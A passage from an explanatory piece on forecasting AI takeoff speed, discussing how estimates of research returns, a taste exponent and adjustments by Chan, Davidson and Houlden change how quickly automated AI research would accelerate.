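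The rapid improvement on TasteVal since December 2025 implied a taste exponent of about 0.98, which would raise x in that central case to 0.67. If that rate of improvement continued and the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after 11 months. Revising the estimate of a constant exponent can therefore change the forecast as much as any plausible trend in returns.

The AI Futures Model also shows how other assumptions can look like changes in returns. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a ratio below 0.7, about twice the overall share. Some inputs speed up progress both before and after the superhuman coder arrives, and the modellers assumed that fast improvement in coding tends to go with fast improvement in taste. Kokotajlo is not sure that early arrival means a faster takeoff, because a later start would let companies accumulate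 far more computing power first.

One reader noticed that takeoff in this model lengthened from 2.7 years to more than four after a change to the predicted growth of AI's time horizon, which also delayed the start of takeoff. One of the modellers delayed the start by the same amount in a different way and got almost the same duration. Takeoff probably lengthened because computing power grows more slowly in later years. β and the speed at which taste improves did not change.

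### Reasons the true returns could be higher or lower

Since the starting value of x matters so much, errors in today's estimates of r could outweigh any later change. Chan and colleagues give several reasons to expect such errors.

Rapid growth in computing power may have inflated the estimates, in which case returns would be lower once hardware stopped growing.

On the other hand, most estimates leave out gains made after the main training run, including better tools for AI agents, and counting these gains could raise r. Companies might also get around a shortage of computing power by learning to predict large-scale results from small experiments, using less of it per experiment, or moving to research that needs fewer experiments.

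Some errors could make the estimates of r either too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill's measure of research effort leaves out neighbouring fields, which distorts their estimates only if the number of researchers in those fields grows at a different rate from the effort they count. Their estimates also measure training efficiency, and nobody knows whether research has similar returns when it makes AI run more efficiently.

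Chan and colleagues also doubt that the law of motion holds for extremely large workforces. Economists have tested the law mostly where growth was a few per cent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion. It also leaves out Trammell's ceiling on parallel work.

Most of these corrections would shift x once, before takeoff begins, but two could change it during takeoff. x could rise if more capable AI kept finding better ways to save computing power, and it would fall if a growing workforce increasingly had to wait for earlier results.

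Two of Davidson and Houlden's adjustments show how large the corrections could be. Their factor of 9/16 for the loss of larger hardware lowers Chan and colleagues' average r from 1.39 to 0.78. With λ at 1.40, x becomes −0.4 and each doubling takes about a third longer than the last. Also including Davidson and Houlden's factor of 2 for capability, by setting η = 2, raises x to 1.0, and progress is ten times as fast after eight months.

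If x starts at 1.0, the tenfold speed-up takes about eight months whether x rises or falls by 0.02 per doubling. If x starts at −0.4 and rises by 0.02 per doubling, progress would keep slowing for 20 doublings, falling to about 6% of its original pace.
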